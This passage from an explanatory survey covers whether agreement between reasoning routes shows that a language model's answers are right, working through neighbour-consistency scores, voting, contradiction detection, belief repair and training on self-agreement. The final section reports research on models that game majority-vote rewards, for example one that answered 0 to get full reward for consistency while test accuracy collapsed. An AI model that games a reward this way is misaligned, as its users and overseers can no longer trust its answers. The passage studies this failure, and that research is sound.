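The product is the geometric mean of the neighbours' scores. If a model always gets the target and seven of its eight neighbours right, and gets the eighth neighbour right half the time, its NCB is 0.92. If it never gets the eighth right, its NCB is zero, however well it does on the rest.

The dataset has 2,000 facts with an average of 7.84 neighbours each. Xu and colleagues selected facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, so repeated sampling would have rated them all equally secure. They ranked these facts by NCB and tested the top and bottom 35% with misleading context, such as other supposed participants in the conversation agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell less for the well-connected facts:

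| Model | Fall for high-NCB facts | Fall for low-NCB facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

The advantage was smaller in some other settings. When OLMo 2 had to reason step by step with misleading documents in the prompt, the drops were 21.9 and 22.6 points.

In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading context reduced its accuracy on them from 100% to 33.8%. The questions themselves stayed the same, so this isn't evidence that most correct answers fail when a question is reworded. The neighbouring questions aren't alternative routes either, since they have their own answers, and the study deliberately leaves out multi-hop reasoning.

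NCB may still predict path consistency. To find out, a tester could compute it for the facts about each bridge entity and see whether routes through well-connected entities disagree less often. The tester should compare equally famous entities, because a model is likely to be more accurate about Australia than about Andorra whichever route the question takes.

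## What agreement proves and how it can correct answers

When two routes give the same answer, either both are right or both have reached the same wrong answer. Suppose each route is right 70% of the time, independently, and two wrong answers match 10% of the time. In 1,000 pairs, both routes are right in 490 (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong in 90 (0.3 × 0.3). Nine of those 90 match, so 499 pairs agree, and 490/499, or 98%, of the agreed answers are right. If wrong answers match 80% of the time, 72 of the 90 match, and the share of agreed answers that are right falls to 490/562, or 87%.

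In general, if $b$ is the share of pairs with both answers right, $w$ the share with both wrong, and $c$ the share of double errors that match, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{b}{b + wc}.$$

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so $c$ is 1, and if each route is right 70% of the time, an agreed answer is right only 84% of the time. On hard questions, an agreed answer can be less likely to be right than a single answer. If each route is right 30% of the time and two wrong answers match 80% of the time, an agreed answer is right 19% of the time. With independent errors, agreement can lower the chance of being right only when each route is wrong more often than right.

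The results of Madhwal and colleagues give a rough estimate of $c$ for a real model. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 answered 54% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 46% when it worked in steps. The two answers agreed on 60% of the questions, and 69% of the agreed answers were right. Both answers were therefore right on about 41% of the questions and both wrong on another 41%. When both were wrong, they matched about 45% of the time, which is the estimate of $c$. If the errors had been independent, both answers would have been wrong on only 25% of the questions. Someone who assumed independent errors, and that two wrong answers match 10% of the time, would have expected 91% of the agreed answers to be right.

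### Why errors coincide

The Olympic and Uluru routes share their last hop. If a model got the shared hop right 78% of the time and each entry fact right 90% of the time across many such pairs, each route would be right about 70% of the time. The two answers would match whenever both entry facts were right, even if the capital was wrong. If wrong entry facts rarely produced a match, about 78% of the matching answers would be right, which is the accuracy of the shared hop.

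A common misconception can have the same effect on routes that share no fact, as in the High Court example. Asking the same question again doesn't help much with such errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that wrong answers a model repeats across random samples stay as common or become more common as models grow. Four kinds of error detector had trouble with them.

Errors also coincide if the model can see its first answer while working on the second route. Suppose that, in the 10% example, the model copies its first answer half the time. Agreed answers are then right 79% of the time instead of 98%. If it always copies, they are right 70% of the time, the same as with one route. Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents this copying.

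### Should a model be inconsistent when it is wrong?

If a model's wrong answers never matched, agreement would prove that an answer was right. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, propose a similar standard, that a good model should be consistent in its correct answers and inconsistent in its wrong ones. They reason that training on a fact concentrates a model's probability on one answer. Without that training, the probability should spread over many answers, so the model's choice should vary.

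They tested 26 models, including open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 3,000 questions whose answers they should have seen in training and 3,000 that no model could answer, such as who will lead a given country in 2040. To measure consistency, they put each answer into 20 multiple-choice questions, each with three distractors and an "unsure" option, and counted how often the model chose its original answer.

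Each model tended to be more consistent when right than when wrong. But models that were more consistent when right were also more consistent when wrong, with a correlation between 0.51 and 0.81 depending on the prompt. Larger models were more consistent in both cases. Zheng and colleagues call this a notable flaw in current models.

The objection is that the standard confuses being wrong with being unsure. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia should, if it reasons well, reach "Sydney" by every route. To be inconsistent only when wrong, it would have to detect its own errors, and then it would do better to correct them or say "I don't know". A user who asks only once is also no better off if the model's wrong answers vary.

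The scoring shows the problem too. For unanswerable questions, Zheng and colleagues use

$$1 - (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{consistency of wrong answers}.$$

A model that invents an answer to every question and then picks at random among the five options is consistent 20% of the time, so it scores 0.8. A model that refuses 80% of the questions and repeats its invented answers on the rest also scores 0.8, although it misleads people far less often. It seems better to ask for varied answers only where the model is unsure, and to give refusals more credit than inconsistent guesses.

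### Voting across versions of a problem

Self-consistency decoding samples several solutions to one prompt and picks the most common answer. Lai and colleagues vary the prompt instead, hoping that wrong answers will agree less often. They tried eight orders of the worked examples, five ways of presenting the problem (the original and four that use the model's own rewriting), and eight languages. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from the Phi-3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and Mistral families.

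The table gives simple averages over the 12 models, calculated from the published results. MGSM contains 250 grade-school problems in several languages, and MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, which the researchers translated by machine:

| Vote over | Solutions | MGSM | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote, English prompt | 1 | 88.3% | 50.5% |
| Orders of the examples | 8 | 89.5% | 55.9% |
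| Phrasings | 5 | 91.5% | 56.9% |
| Languages | 8 | 89.7% | 56.4% |
| Phrasings and languages | 12 | 92.4% | 60.9% |
| All three | 19 | 91.9% | 60.5% |

One MGSM problem shows how voting across languages can correct an answer. Each week, a student has three one-hour classes on each of three days and two two-hour classes on each of two days, and the question is how many hours of class that makes in 16 weeks. Qwen2.5-72B answered 160 in English and 112 in Bengali, but gave the right answer, 272, in the other nine languages. A majority vote therefore selects 272.

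Adding the eight orders to the other variations slightly lowered the average. Changing the order rarely changes a model's answer, so these votes mostly repeat one another and may outvote more varied ones. The phrasings have a similar weakness. The four rewritten prompts use only two rewritings, so a detail lost from one can spoil two votes. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B scored only 24% and 22% on the two prompts that used its first rewriting. The vote over all five phrasings reached 67%, below the 74% the model scored when it rewrote and solved the problem in one response.

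Some of the gain comes from voting itself and would appear without any variation. Lai and colleagues compared using several languages with repeated sampling in English on GSM8K. Using several languages did better for Qwen2.5 with at least 16 solutions, but slightly worse for Llama 3.1. Both methods generally needed 8 to 16 solutions to beat a single one, which takes correspondingly more compute.

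All these variations keep the facts of the problem the same. A vote across routes that use different facts would give some protection against a factual error, but if the last step in three of five routes is to name the capital of Australia, and the model wrongly names Sydney each time, Sydney will still win the vote.

### Contradictions behind an agreed answer

Two chains of reasoning can reach the same answer and still contradict each other. A model that places Billy Giles's death in Belfast in one chain and Liverpool in another will answer "pound sterling" both times. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such contradictions help to detect wrong answers. Its benchmark, R2PE, has about 38,300 items from eight datasets and models of the GPT-4 generation or earlier, with five written solutions per item.

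One question asks for the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage taker in *Hostage for a Day*. GPT-4 answered "American" four times and "Canadian", the correct answer, once. Majority voting accepts "American", but the solutions that gave this answer contain conflicting information about who the actor was.

To measure such conflicts, a separate model estimates how strongly one sentence supports or contradicts another. For each sentence of one solution, the program finds the sentence in the other solution that supports it best, then keeps the lowest of these values, so a single contradicted sentence is enough to lower the result. The average over all pairs of solutions, $s$, lies between −1 and 1. If $k$ of the $n$ answers match, the combined score is

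$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2k - n}{n} + s\right),$$

and the program rejects the answer if this is below zero. With four matching answers out of five, the first term is 0.6, so the program rejects the answer only if $s$ is below −0.6.

If all five answers match, the first term is 1 and the score can't fall below zero, however badly the solutions conflict. The rule therefore never rejects a unanimous answer to an open question, the case in which coinciding errors are hardest to notice. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, Xu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.4, so the rule can reject a unanimous answer.

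The combined score beat agreement alone by an average of 5.1 points in F1, with the largest gains on the two multi-hop datasets (7.0 points on HotpotQA and 9.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA). Agreement alone had higher precision but missed many wrong answers, so part of this gain may come from rejecting more answers. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, improved by 3.0 points on average and rose in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. The comparison with two other detectors is less trustworthy, because their published scores are identical on several different datasets.

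The chains in a path-consistency test should differ. If one chain says "Sydney hosted the 2000 Games" and another is about Uluru, the second chain's lack of support for that claim isn't a sign of error. A tester who borrows this method should therefore look for contradictions between chains and ignore missing support.

### Repairing a graph of beliefs

A more ambitious method collects the beliefs behind an answer and changes some of them until they fit together. BeliefBank, from 2021, did this with rules that people had written by hand. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model supply the rules as well. Their system, REFLEX, answers a multiple-choice question as follows:

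1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle."
2. The model gives reasons that would make the statement true, then reasons for those reasons, down to a fixed depth. The system also adds the negation of each statement.
3. The model judges whether each statement is true and whether each set of reasons really implies its conclusion. The system records the model's confidence in every judgment.
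4. The system adds constraints: a statement and its negation shouldn't both be true, and exactly one option should be.
5. A solver finds the cheapest way to remove the contradictions, and the system answers with the option that it now counts as true.

The solver chooses the repair that minimizes the total confidence of the beliefs it reverses and the rules it breaks. It can therefore reverse two weak beliefs instead of one strong one if their combined confidence is lower.

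In the ice example, the model accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two reasons imply "Heating ice will leave a puddle." Yet it rejected that conclusion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose its confidence was 0.9 and 0.8 in the two reasons, 0.7 in the implication and 0.4 in the rejection. Reversing the rejection resolves the contradiction by changing the judgment with the lowest confidence, and it produces the right answer.

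The experiments used a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters on three sets of science questions. Consistency here is the share of rules with accepted reasons whose conclusion the system also accepts:

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
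| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

The solver is designed to reduce contradictions, so higher consistency is almost guaranteed. Accuracy changed by at most about five questions out of 500.

An example from Kassner and colleagues helps explain why. The model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but it was confident in the false beliefs that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water. The solver removed the contradiction by reversing the model's correct answer, which made the beliefs more consistent but the answer wrong. Like the solver, Lin and colleagues' 2025 repair of orderings needed most of the model's answers to be right.

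### Training a model to agree with itself

Kassner and colleagues left the model unchanged, but suggested training it further on the repaired beliefs. By 2023 other researchers were already training models directly on agreement, and since 2025 many have done so with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some responses over others. The model answers a question several times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct, so nobody has to supply the right answers. Training then makes the responses that gave that answer more likely.

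*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that if training always rewards the model's already most likely answer, the probability of that answer tends towards 1, whether or not it is true. Such training can therefore remove disagreement on a single question without correcting the answer.

Training on many questions at once can do better. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, once with majority answers and once with true answers. After 20 steps of majority training, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points with true answers. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for true answers. So most of the improvement came from making the model give its majority answer more reliably.

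The model corrected some of its majority errors. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems, none of which were used in training. After training, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would produce. Wilson and colleagues explain that each training step combines 256 problems, so mistakes specific to single problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while correct answers push it in a common direction.

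To test this, they reversed about 20% of the right and wrong marks. Random reversals left the expected direction of the update unchanged. When they chose the reversals by response length, the update's similarity to the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical. They expect majority training to fail on widely shared misconceptions for the same reason. Their training runs were short and used only one model, from a family that can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

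Agreement is less informative after repeated training on the same questions. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as locked once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on 1,792 locked questions, and the models never switched to another answer on any of them. When two answers start with similar probabilities, chance in the first few votes can decide which one wins, and on hard questions the winner is often wrong. Asking a locked question again reveals almost nothing, because the model will nearly always repeat its answer.

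Longer training can also undo earlier gains in accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), performance on test problems peaked and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement jumped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

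The Co-Rewarding method comes closer to a path-consistency test. As *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes it, the model answers both a question and a paraphrase, and the majority answer to each serves as the correct answer for the other. This should discourage answers that depend on one wording. But *DE-Venus* (2026) points out that the result still depends on the quality and diversity of the model's own answers.

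No published experiment seems to reward agreement between routes through different facts. If agreement alone were rewarded, two routes that both wrongly answered "Sydney" would get the same reward as two that both correctly answered "Canberra". *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) avoids this problem for questions about an original image and a rotated version. It rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus only if the two answers agree and are correct. The same rule would work for routes, but it requires knowing the correct answers.

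Anyone who tries this should hold some conclusions out of training and count the four outcomes on them before and after. More pairs with both answers right would mean accuracy had improved. If only the pairs with the same wrong answer became more common, the agreement rate would rise, but each agreement would be weaker evidence of a right answer.
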